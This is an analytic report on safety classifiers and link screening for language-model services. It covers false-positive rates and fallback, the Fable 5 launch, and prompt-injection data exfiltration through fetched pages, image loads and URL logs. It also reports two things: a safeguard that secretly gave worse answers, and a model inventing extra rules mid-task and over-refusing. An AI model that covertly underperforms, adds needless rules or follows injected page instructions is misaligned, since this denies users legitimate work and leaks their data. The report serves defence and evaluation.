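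Benchmark precision can mislead even more. Mayoral-Vilches reports a precision of 98.4% for the combination of the head and generated verdicts, but 2,000 of his 2,210 test prompts were attacks, so a screen that flagged every prompt would have had a precision of 90.5%. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the combination's precision would fall to 0.6%, even with the same recall and false-positive rate. Shire and Kim similarly calculated that the precision of their DeBERTa encoder would be 89% if one prompt in ten were an attack and 7% if one in 1,000 were.

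Researchers often report the AUC, which doesn't change with the base rate. This makes it useful for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't show how many flags will be wrong. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) demonstrates this with detectors that check the record of an agent's tool calls after a session for signs that an attacker took control. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every correct one.

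They also reviewed eleven evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that contained both kinds of session, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Tests of prompt screens have the same problem. Attacks make up 53% of the ordinary test in *PIDS-Bench* and about two-thirds of PromptScreen's test.

Knowing the base rate of attacks isn't enough to predict precision from a benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and changed only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. The same detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. Two services with the same screen, threshold and attack rate could therefore differ threefold in how often a flag is right, because one service's honest users send more prompts that resemble attacks.

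## What is done with a flagged prompt

When the screen flags a prompt, the service can refuse it, remove part of it, run a second check, log the flag and carry on, or pass the prompt to a weaker model. It can also relax the screen for users whose identity and work it has verified. How much harm a false alarm does depends heavily on which of these the operator chooses, but an attack that the screen misses reaches the main model regardless.

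| Response | If the prompt was harmless | If the prompt was an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user gets no answer | The attacker gets nothing, but learns that the screen noticed |
| Remove the offending part | The model answers a slightly different question | Anything the screen failed to remove reaches the model |
| Run a second check | The user waits and the service pays for the check | The second check may clear it |
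| Log and let through | A reviewer may waste time on it | The attack goes ahead |
| Send to a weaker model | The user gets a worse answer | The attacker gets the weaker model's help |
| Admit verified users | Honest users without approval stay blocked | A dishonest member or a stolen account gets through |

Removal works best when the harmful part is separate from the rest. In the recruiter's case, the system can delete the hidden line from the CV and still score the candidate. But if the screen deletes the hotel's request for an arrival time, the translation will still read well, and the translator may send it out without noticing that a sentence is missing.

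Logging alone does not stop a flagged prompt, but it can reveal an attack spread over many innocent-looking prompts. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, look for patterns of misuse across several requests.

Fallback, which means sending the prompt to a weaker model, limits the harm from someone who wants the stronger model's knowledge or skill. It helps much less against prompt injection, because a model needs little skill to follow an instruction hidden in a web page, and an older model may well be easier to hijack.

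When false alarms cost less, an operator can afford more of them. Let p be the probability that a prompt is an attack, h the harm that the response prevents if it is one, and c the cost to the user if it isn't. The response is worthwhile when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means when

p > c / (c + h)

Suppose refusing an honest user does 1 unit of harm and refusing an attacker prevents 99. The service should then refuse any prompt with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. If fallback does only 0.2 units of harm to an honest user and prevents 90 units from an attacker, the threshold drops to about 0.22%. Classifier scores are often poor estimates of the attack probability p, and nobody can put a reliable number on the harm h from a biological weapon. But the formula shows why a company might flag far more prompts when each flagged user still gets an answer, as Anthropic did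 with Fable 5.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, and differs only in its extra safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models says Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. An attacker who triggers the classifiers gets no more help than Anthropic already offered the public.

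What users see after a prompt is flagged depends on how they reach the model. Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps automatically switch to another model and show a notice naming the model that answered. The API returns a refusal with a reason and a category by default, but developers can write their own retry or turn on automatic fallback. A company that did neither would have no answer to show its customers. OpenAI leaves it to the user to retry on a weaker model.

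According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. But Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its classifiers also detect harmful output, so some flags may come after the model has started work. That would fit the complaints about sessions stopping mid-task that Constantin (2026) reports in *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*.

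Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, says the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The share of prompts must be smaller, because a session usually contains several. If every session had 20 prompts, each with the same independent chance of a flag, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of prompts. The rate also varies widely between users. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology teacher might have seen a fallback every day while a tax lawyer never saw one.

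Fable 5's safeguards sometimes flagged plainly harmless prompts. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a journalist asked the model "What is protein?" the day after the launch and got a downgrade, though the same question soon got a normal response. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy." When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a suspension, it added a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

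Fallback also made the model hard to test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or Opus 4.8 answered them. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own comparisons. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says Fable 5 scored zero on tasks in AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, whenever the safeguards intervened. Few business workflows involve hacking or pathogens, so many of those interventions were probably false alarms.

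Anthropic could have avoided most of this by holding the model back until the classifiers were more precise, but it says that would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. Launching early was clearly better for the many users who never ask about biology or security. Biologists lost little compared with a delay, since they could still use Opus, but they had to put up with a product advertised as having abilities they could not use.

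### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another restriction, on requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that prepare and run a model's initial training or designing the chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the system card. When Fable 5 detected such a request, it would give a worse answer instead of falling back to another model, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

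In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card, which named three general ways to weaken the answer. The first was modifying the user's prompt. The second was using steering vectors, lists of numbers that the service adds to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The third was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

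Anthropic explained that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical restriction would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". In the revised card, Anthropic also says it worries about speeding up AI development in general and helping developers whose safeguards may be weaker. These reasons support the restriction but don't explain why it was hidden. The case for hiding it is presumably that someone willing to break the terms would also be willing to reword a request that visibly failed.

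Researchers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secrecy appalling, and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the frontier anyway and concentrate power.

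On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company revised the system card on 11 June, and requests that trigger this safeguard now go openly to an Opus model, as requests that trigger the other safeguards do. The change addressed Lambert's objection but not Howard's, because the restriction on frontier development remains.

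The best argument for a hidden safeguard is that an attacker can use a visible one to learn whether each attempt has worked. If a clear notice follows every failure, he can vary a request until the notice stops appearing. If the answer is quietly weakened instead, he can't tell that the attempt failed and may waste days on bad advice. But a developer of language models can usually check an answer by running the code and measuring the result, or by putting the same question to another model. Secrecy would have slowed a well-funded competitor but might not have stopped it.

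Honest users lose more, because they can no longer tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are poor for ordinary reasons, and the safeguard spoils 0.03% of requests. When a user gets a poor answer, the chance that the safeguard caused it is then about 0.6% on average. For a university team that studies training methods and triggers the safeguard on a tenth of its requests, the chance would be about 69%. Anthropic could reassure most of its customers with the first figure, but the team could not know which figure applied to it.

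Hidden errors also go unreported. The journalist who asked about protein knew something had gone wrong because Fable 5 notified him of the downgrade. A student whose training script came back subtly worse would probably blame the model or herself, and Anthropic would not receive the complaint it needed to correct the classifier. Without a notice, researchers who benchmark the model would publish scores that understated its ability in some areas.

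A visible restriction was the better choice here. As thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict frontier development but made a serious mistake by hiding the restriction. A hidden safeguard might be easier to defend if probing made a visible one nearly useless and false alarms did little damage, but neither seems true of advice about training code.

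Users remained suspicious long after the policy ended. In November 2026, they accused Claude of sabotaging long machine-learning projects, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to do this and attributed some of the trouble to excessive caution. He said that during a long task, Claude can invent extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. His explanation may well be right, but users had reason to doubt it after the June episode.

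Anthropic has also tried a restriction that needs no classifier. While training Fable 5.2, it limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving language-model architectures. Help Net Security reports that the model is roughly level with Opus 5.5 at those skills. This restriction can't misjudge a prompt, and rewording a request won't restore a skill the model never acquired. But Anthropic also can't enable the skill for a researcher it trusts.

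### The August update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

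The change mostly benefited ordinary users and clinicians. Fable 5 became much more likely to answer questions about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology, and to help healthcare professionals with clinical tasks. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that this left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

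In these subjects, useful work can closely resemble preparation for an attack. Anthropic cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier could easily mistake their questions for a poisoner's. Anthropic also argues that sophisticated attackers know this and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A more detailed constitution can help a classifier separate a patient's question from a virologist's, but it can't help it tell an honest virologist from a dishonest one who writes the same prompt.

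The 85% figure measures the fall in the number of flags and does not directly measure attacks. Suppose the old classifier had flagged 1,000 biology requests, of which 900 were harmless and 100 were the dual-use requests that Anthropic wants to block. After an 85% fall, 150 flags remain. These might include all 100 dual-use requests and only 50 harmless ones, which would be an excellent result. But they could also include 70 dual-use requests and 80 harmless ones, in which case 30% of the dual-use requests would now reach Fable 5.

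Anthropic did not publish the new classifier's miss rate. It says only that it verified the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Raising the old classifier's threshold could also have cut fallbacks by 85%, while missing more attacks. The new classifier is probably more accurate because it was retrained on better rules, but showing this would require the miss rates before and after the update on the same set of prompts.

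Anthropic reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and says the safeguards are just as robust. Le Goff points out in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that the 55% figure comes from the company's own tests and doesn't give the chance that a particular request will go through. He also describes an independent test in which Fable 5.2 fell back when asked for a plan to harden an application (make it more difficult to attack), which is defensive work that a security team might request every week.

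The fallback model now depends on the field. With Fable 5.2, Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests, while the older Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests. Opus 5 also has cybersecurity classifiers, which route requests for penetration testing and exploits to Opus 4.8, according to SecurityWeek. Sending Fable's blocked security requests straight to Opus 4.8 avoids a second switch. However, a security engineer whose request is flagged gets help from a model several releases old, so false alarms in that field do more harm as the main model improves.

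### Access for verified users

The same prompt could come from a hired tester or a criminal, and a better classifier can't tell which. Verifying a user's work adds evidence from outside the prompt. It also makes a flag less likely to be correct, because attacks should be rarer among verified users. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 1,000 was an attack and the false-positive rate was 0.05%, about 64% of flags were correct. If verification lowers the share of attacks to one in 100,000 and the false-positive rate stays the same, fewer than 2% of flags are correct, and refusing every flagged prompt would mostly block the legitimate users the programme is meant to help.

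In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of selected defenders of important software access to its first Mythos model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a separate Cyber Verification Program that gave other vetted defenders reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet. On 6 October, the company expanded the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and Glasswing's existing members move to the Specialized Access tier.

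Biologists had to wait longer. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results the company had obtained with Mythos and Opus models together, but acknowledged that its most capable model still blocked life-science research tasks for others. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. By November, organisations could apply through either programme for Mythos 5.2, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5.2.

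These programmes avoid some of the screen's errors but introduce vetting errors. A verified company may employ a dishonest analyst or lose control of an account, and the attacker then has a stronger model with fewer classifiers screening its prompts. Anthropic therefore keeps monitoring verified users. Mythos models require 30 days of data retention by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. For customers who can't let Anthropic keep their prompts, the company is testing a system that monitors data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

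Wrongly flagging harmless prompts affects people without institutional backing. Anthropic says its programmes are for organisations, security teams and life-science professionals. A computer security student who wants to understand an old exploit may have no employer to vouch for her, so she has to rely on the classifier to label her prompt correctly.

A company can also limit what users can do with a model instead of checking who they are. Claude Enterprise customers outside the Cyber Verification Program can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. These customers can use the stronger model to find bugs, but they have no open chat window for other requests. This reduces the opportunities for misuse, though a customer could still scan someone else's code.

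OpenAI also appears to separate its security model from its general one. Anthropic's comparison table for Mythos 5.2 lists GPT-6 Cyber for a cybersecurity test and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, for most other work. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on the cybersecurity test and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but each company's result comes from different tasks, so the scores don't show which model is better. They also don't measure how strictly either company vets its users, which matters more to the safety of such a programme than a few points on a benchmark.

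## Finding links in a prompt and looking them up

The address of a phishing page may differ from a genuine one by a single letter, and a jailbreak classifier isn't designed to detect the difference. Services therefore check links separately. They find each web address in the text, convert it to a standard form and look it up in a list of known malicious addresses. This is quick and works well for pages that someone has already reported, but much less well for new ones.

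### What a link can do

A link in a prompt is only text until something requests the address. This can happen when a tool fetches the page for the model, the application loads an image or a preview from the link, or the model repeats the link to someone who clicks it.

A plain chatbot has no tool for opening pages. If a customer pastes in a link from a text message and asks whether the refund page is genuine, the model can only guess from the address. The model never receives the page, so the page's contents can't manipulate it, but the customer may give her card details to a scammer if the model wrongly reassures her.

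Even a plain chatbot can leak data if it displays images from other sites. The reader's browser requests each image as soon as the reply appears, and the image's address can contain text from the conversation. Gemini does not display external images, according to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Messaging apps that preview links create a similar risk. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* notes that a preview makes the same kind of network request as a click, even if nobody clicks the link.

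A browsing agent fetches pages and adds their text to the model's prompt, so an attacker's page can deliver a prompt injection. The victim is usually the agent's user, whose private data the agent can read. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how a URL alone can leak that data. Websites commonly log the URLs that visitors request, so if an attacker gets the agent to request a URL on the attacker's site that contains the user's email address, the attacker can read the email address in the site's log. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a weakness of this kind, since fixed, that exposed users' saved information and location.

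The user may not notice an attack that comes through a linked page. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that automatically added a preview of a linked page to the model's prompt. The user asked only for a summary. Over 480 runs, the agent sent private data to the attacker about 89% of the time, and in 95% of those cases a check of its final answer found nothing wrong. The agent used a small, seven-billion-parameter model, and the researchers had put the private data in its prompt, so a commercial agent might leak far less often. But checking the answer is a poor defence for any agent, because the leak happens in a network request and may leave no trace in the answer.

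A document summariser can harm people who never saw the original document. If a supplier's PDF contains a phishing link and the model copies it into a summary, a colleague who receives the summary may click the link, perhaps more readily because the summary came from the company's own software. Gemini replaces such a link with the words "suspicious link removed" and keeps the rest of the summary. Model Armor blocks the whole response, so the reader gets the same protection but loses the summary.

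A check on the user's prompt would find the customer's refund link but miss any link that an agent comes across later. An agent therefore needs a check before every fetch, and a summariser needs one on its output.

### Taking an address apart

Suppose a user's prompt contains this invented address, under a domain reserved for examples:

`https://Files.Example.com:443/team/../invoices//%6Day.html?id=7#total`

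The screen first has to find links in the prompt, usually by searching for a pattern. OpenAI's *URL Filter* page describes a component of the company's Guardrails library that uses patterns to find full addresses, bare domain names and numeric IP addresses. A loose pattern produces false alarms. For example, it might match the file name `setup.py`, because `.py` is Paraguay's domain ending. A strict pattern that requires `https://` would miss bare domains, which many applications turn into clickable links.

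Model Armor extracts text from PDFs and Office files, but Google Cloud notes that it doesn't screen images embedded in them, so it would miss a link that appears only in an image.

The screen then splits the address into parts and normalises them, because many different spellings can lead to the same page and a list that holds only one of them would miss the rest. Under the rules in Google's *URLs and Hashing*, the example changes as follows:

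| Part | As written | Used in the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Dropped |
| Host | `Files.Example.com` | `files.example.com` |
| Port | `443` | Dropped |
| Path | `/team/../invoices//%6Day.html` | `/invoices/may.html` |
| Query | `id=7` | `id=7` |
| Fragment | `total` | Dropped |

The screen converts the host to lower case. In the path, `%6D` is a code for the letter m, and the screen decodes such codes repeatedly until none are left. It then removes the two dots along with the folder before them, and reduces the double slash to a single one. The fragment only sets where the browser scrolls on the page, so it doesn't affect which page the server returns.

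Google also requires the screen to convert domain names with non-English letters into an ASCII form called Punycode, which makes look-alike names easy to tell apart. For example, a Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a", and Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that such look-alikes can get past domain filters.

Next, the screen identifies the registered domain, the part that somebody bought. Here it is `example.com`, and its owner can put any name in front of it, so an address beginning `yourbank.example.com` belongs to that owner, not the bank. Lakera's *Malicious Links* lists such addresses among the common ways to make people trust a link. The screen can't just take the last two parts of the host, because in `example.co.uk` that would give `co.uk`, and thousands of unrelated companies have registered names under it. Instead, the screen uses the Public Suffix List, a shared catalogue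 of such endings, to find where the registered domain begins.

Finally, the address may redirect, meaning the server sends the visitor to a different address. The screen can detect this only by contacting the server. This takes time, alerts the site's owner and may use up a link that works only once. If the screen doesn't follow the redirect, it checks only the first address.

A screen for a plain chatbot can reasonably skip following redirects, since the model won't visit the page. An agent's fetching tool should check the next address at each redirect before following it. Lan and colleagues found that analysing redirects and restricting the agent to approved domains worked considerably better than defences in the prompt. NeuralTrust's *URL analyzer* describes a more thorough screen that fetches every linked page and scans it for jailbreaks, though fetching unknown pages creates its own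 risks.

### Blocklists and allowlists

A blocklist stops known bad addresses and lets everything else through, while an allowlist permits only approved addresses. An airline's agent may need only the airline's own pages and a few airports' sites, so an allowlist would suit it, but a research assistant limited to a few dozen sites would be nearly useless.

OpenAI's URL Filter blocks every address except those the operator adds to its allowlist. By default, it also rejects any address that uses a scheme other than `https` or contains a username or password. Attackers can disguise the real host with a username that looks like a trusted site.

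The same allowlist entry can cover different hosts in different products. In OpenAI's filter, `example.com` normally covers only that host and its `www` version. In Anthropic's web fetch tool, it also covers every other subdomain, including `files.example.com`. An operator who copied a list from OpenAI's filter to Anthropic's tool could approve many more hosts than intended.

Approving a domain also means trusting everyone who can publish on it. In January 2026, Willison described an injection in one email that made the assistant Superhuman AI send content from dozens of other messages, including medical and legal ones, to an attacker. Superhuman had allowed images to load from Google's document domain, which also hosts Google Forms, and an attacker's form could store any data in a request. Superhuman has fixed the problem, but many other popular domains let strangers publish.

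OpenAI's agents check whether a link's exact address appears in an index of the public web, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, it probably contains no user's secrets, and the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the warning can show the user exactly what information the request would send. OpenAI doesn't rely on a list of trusted sites, because a link on a trusted site can redirect the agent elsewhere and a strict list can cause frequent false alarms.

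Anthropic's tool uses a simpler rule. Claude can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or a search result, and not ones it has composed itself. Willison (2025) objected that applications often paste untrusted text into the user's message, so an attacker's link can qualify. A second gap became public in July 2026. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul used links on pages Claude had already fetched to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

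These rules stop an agent from leaking data through an address, but they don't make the page safe to read. OpenAI acknowledges that a public page with a familiar address can still contain harmful instructions.

### How Safe Browsing looks up an address

Google Safe Browsing is a blocklist of phishing pages, malware sites and similar threats. Google's *Overview* of version 5, the current version, describes two kinds of query. The client (here, the screen) can send the whole address, which is simpler, or only short pieces of hashes. A hash is a fixed-length number calculated from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a completely different hash. Safe Browsing uses SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes.

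The client first turns the normalised address into a set of expressions by combining hosts and paths. The example produces eight:

| With the full host | With the registered domain |
|---|---|
| `files.example.com/invoices/may.html?id=7` | `example.com/invoices/may.html?id=7` |
| `files.example.com/invoices/may.html` | `example.com/invoices/may.html` |
| `files.example.com/invoices/` | `example.com/invoices/` |
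| `files.example.com/` | `example.com/` |

A web address with many parts can produce up to 30 combinations of host and path to look up. Google's *SafeBrowsing Design*, which describes an early version of Safe Browsing, explains that checking these combinations helps against an attacker who keeps changing addresses on one site. If Google lists `files.example.com/`, every page on that host matches.

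The client then hashes each expression. Under the procedure in Google's *Real Time Mode*, it first compares the hashes with the Global Cache, a downloaded list of sites that are probably harmless. If any expression is in that cache, the client does not query the server and checks only its own downloaded threat lists. Otherwise, it takes the first four bytes of each hash, checks for recent stored responses, and sends Google the prefixes that have none.

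Suppose the hash of the first expression begins `3a7f91c4`. The server receives those eight characters, which represent four bytes, and returns every full hash in its list of known threats that starts with them. The client compares the returned hashes with its own 32-byte hashes. If one is identical, the address is unsafe. If none is, the match in the first four bytes was a coincidence.

Such coincidences are common enough to matter. About 4.3 billion four-byte prefixes are possible. With five million threats on the list, a harmless expression would share a prefix with one of them about once in 860 times, so about 1% of harmless addresses with eight expressions would match something. A contributor to *Update API*, a discussion of the previous version, also says that a partial match needs a second check before it is treated as a threat.

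The server doesn't receive the address and can't calculate it from a prefix. If the web contained a trillion different expressions, about 230 of them would share each prefix. But eight prefixes sent together reveal much more than one. Google could hash all the addresses in its search index and look for one that produces the whole set, and an unrelated address would match even two given prefixes only about once in 18 quintillion times. The protocol therefore makes the address of a public page harder to identify, but not impossible. Google allows clients to send the prefixes in separate requests or mix in random ones, which would make this matching harder.

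A client can also hide its user's IP address from Google by sending an encrypted request through another company's relay. Fastly runs the relay for Chrome. According to 9to5Google, the relay sees the user's IP address but not the prefixes, while Google sees the prefixes but not the IP address. The relay matters less when a company screens prompts on its own servers, because even without it Google would see the company's IP address rather than the customer's.

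An operator who doesn't want to store lists can contact the server for every check, as described in Google's *No Storage Real Time Mode*. This is simpler to run but uses more network traffic. A company that charges for its chatbot can't use any of these modes, because Google's *safebrowsing/v5 library* page restricts the service to non-commercial use and directs businesses to a separate product, Web Risk.

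### Two product rules compared

Model Armor's filter looks for malicious URLs but scans only the first 256 in a prompt or response. Lakera, a company that sells screening tools for language models, has a detector that flags any URL outside the million most popular domains. The invented cases below show how the two rules differ, assuming that Model Armor mainly recognises known threats.

| Link in a document | Model Armor | Lakera |
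|---|---|---|
| Known phishing page on an obscure domain, 12th link | Flags | Flags |
| The same page, 300th link | Misses | Flags |
| Phishing page on a domain registered this morning | Probably misses | Flags |
| Attacker's new form on a popular document-sharing site | Probably misses | Misses |
| A village school's website | Passes | Probably flags |

Model Armor checks only the first 256 links in a prompt. Few chat messages contain that many, but a long report easily can, and in one with 400 links the last 144 would go unchecked. An operator can avoid this by submitting long documents in sections. The filter's false alarms should mostly come from outdated information. For example, it might flag a bakery's website that criminals took over last month, even though the baker has since cleaned it up.

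Lakera's rule works well on new phishing domains because almost none of them are popular, but most legitimate websites aren't popular either. Suppose one link in 1,000 is malicious and 10% of harmless links lead outside the top million. Even if the detector caught every malicious link, only about 1% of its flags would be correct. A flag shows only that a site is obscure, as the detector's name, "Unknown Links", suggests.

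The operator can't adjust the detector's threshold, but can add trusted domains. This works for a company that knows its suppliers, but is much less practical for a public chatbot, whose users might paste in a link to any school or bakery. A service should therefore respond to Lakera's flag by making the link unclickable or asking before fetching it, and refuse outright only when the address is on a list of known threats.

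### New addresses, changed pages and private links

No blocklist can include a page that nobody has reported. Google acknowledges that downloaded lists have become less effective as threats have grown in number and speed, so version 5 checks unfamiliar addresses with the server by default. This protects users sooner after Google lists a page, but it doesn't shorten the time Google takes to discover the page. An attacker who sends a new link to one person may have finished using it by then. Learned classifiers, which judge an address by its features, are meant to catch such links.

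A page can also change after the screen has checked it. In an example from Lakera, a user gives an agent a harmless prompt that leads it to a page someone has hacked and filled with hostile instructions. The page's address hasn't changed, and its domain may have had a good reputation for years. A server can also show different pages to different visitors. Paul's page showed its hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a screen that didn't would have missed the text.

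An agent can avoid both problems by fetching the page once, screening that copy and giving the same copy to the model. Lakera's example does this by placing the check between the fetching tool and the model. This doesn't protect a person who clicks the link later. Anthropic's fetch tool stores copies of pages, so Claude might summarise yesterday's harmless version while the user opens a page that has since changed. Only a check at the moment of the click, such as the one in the user's browser, can protect them then.

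Checking a private link can itself do harm. Anyone who has the address of a shared document or a password reset page may be able to open it, so a screen that sends the whole address to an outside service may give that service access too. Safe Browsing's hash queries are much safer because they send only short hash prefixes, but how much they hide depends on how hard the secret is to guess. The server can't recover a long random code from a few bytes. But if the secret is a customer number below one million and the server already knows the rest of the address, it can hash all one million possibilities and see which one fits the prefixes.

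The screen could look up only the host, which would keep the path and query private, but it then couldn't recognise a single phishing page on an otherwise legitimate site. OpenAI's index has a different problem, since a crawler should never have seen a properly private link. A user who asks the agent to open her own shared document may therefore get a warning, even though the link is genuine.

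## Classifying links that no list contains

When a link is on no list, a screen has to use the address, the page behind it, or both to predict whether the link is dangerous. The address arrives with the prompt, and a small classifier can score it in a millisecond or two. The page offers more evidence, such as a copied logo or a form asking for a password, but the screen has to fetch it and then take another second or more to judge it.

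### Scoring the address

The oldest classifiers convert an address into hand-made features, which are measurements chosen by a person. *AURA* (2026), a paper on detecting dangerous emails, lists early examples such as the randomness of the text, number of subdomains, age of the domain and counts of special characters. The domain's age isn't visible in the address, so the screen would have to look it up. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) leave out features that need a lookup because a real-time check should finish within a few hundred milliseconds.

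Classifiers usually measure randomness as Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the fraction of the text's characters that are c. The word "banana" has an entropy of about 1.46 bits, and the string "x7kq2v" has about 2.58. But "planet" also scores 2.58, because it has six different characters, so a classifier needs other features to tell a word from gibberish.

In *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification*, Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud (2026) describe a 30-feature classifier they built for a graduation project at an Egyptian university. The feature it relied on most scores how common an address's characters are in a list of popular domains. A large set of decision trees combines the features into a probability of phishing in about 1.6 milliseconds per address. They trained the classifier on addresses from two public collections and tested it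 on 44,896 others from the same collections. Their best model missed 59 of 24,601 phishing addresses and flagged 20 of 20,295 legitimate ones, a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

That result is less impressive than it looks. Ismail and colleagues warn that a model trained mostly on addresses beginning with `www` classifies plain `google.com` as phishing. A test set from the same collections would hardly reveal this, because most of its addresses also begin with `www`. In the version of their system that checks links for users, they set this classifier's score to zero and rely on a threat list and a second model instead.

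They also put a simple set of rules in front of the classifier. The rules pass any of the 10,000 most popular domains, which takes about 43 nanoseconds, and flag any other domain that is one character away from a popular one, which takes at most about 51 microseconds. They also flag a well-known brand name in a subdomain. The rules keep the classifier from misjudging `google.com`, but a village school's website still goes to the classifier. They would also flag the site of a small firm whose short name is one letter away from a popular site's.

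Other classifiers use fewer features or learn their own. *A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* (2026) reports 99.24% accuracy at 1.2 milliseconds per address with a small neural network and 16 features. The framework checks a blocklist first, so the network judges only unlisted addresses.

A character-level neural classifier learns patterns from a link's character sequence, such as a digit replacing a letter. *Phishing Detection System* (Dubey, 2025) combines one with decision trees that use 36 hand-made features, giving the neural score 60% of the weight. Token-level classifiers use transformer encoders like those that detect jailbreak attempts. *AURA* describes one called URLTran, which encodes token positions in a way designed for web addresses and outperformed general-purpose encoders trained for the same task.

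All these methods miss attacks that leave no trace in the address. *AURA* points out that the deception may be entirely in the message around an ordinary-looking link. The address also stays the same when a legitimate website, such as a bakery's, is hacked.

### Asking a language model about the address

A general language model can judge an address without training on labelled links. In a zero-shot test, it receives only an instruction and the address, while a few-shot test adds some labelled examples. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested three commercial models both ways in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection*, using 5,000 phishing and 5,000 legitimate addresses from PhiUSIIL, one of the two collections that Ismail and colleagues used.

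They describe their recall figures as averages over both classes, but the error counts show that "recall" in the main test is the share of legitimate addresses that a model recognised. These are the rates that follow from their results:

| Model | Examples given | Phishing caught | Legitimate addresses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 82.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | Six | 88.3% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 87.8% | 12.7% |
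| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Six | 89.7% | 4.7% |
| Grok 3 Beta | None | 81.0% | 2.6% |
| Grok 3 Beta | Six | 95.0% | 6.9% |

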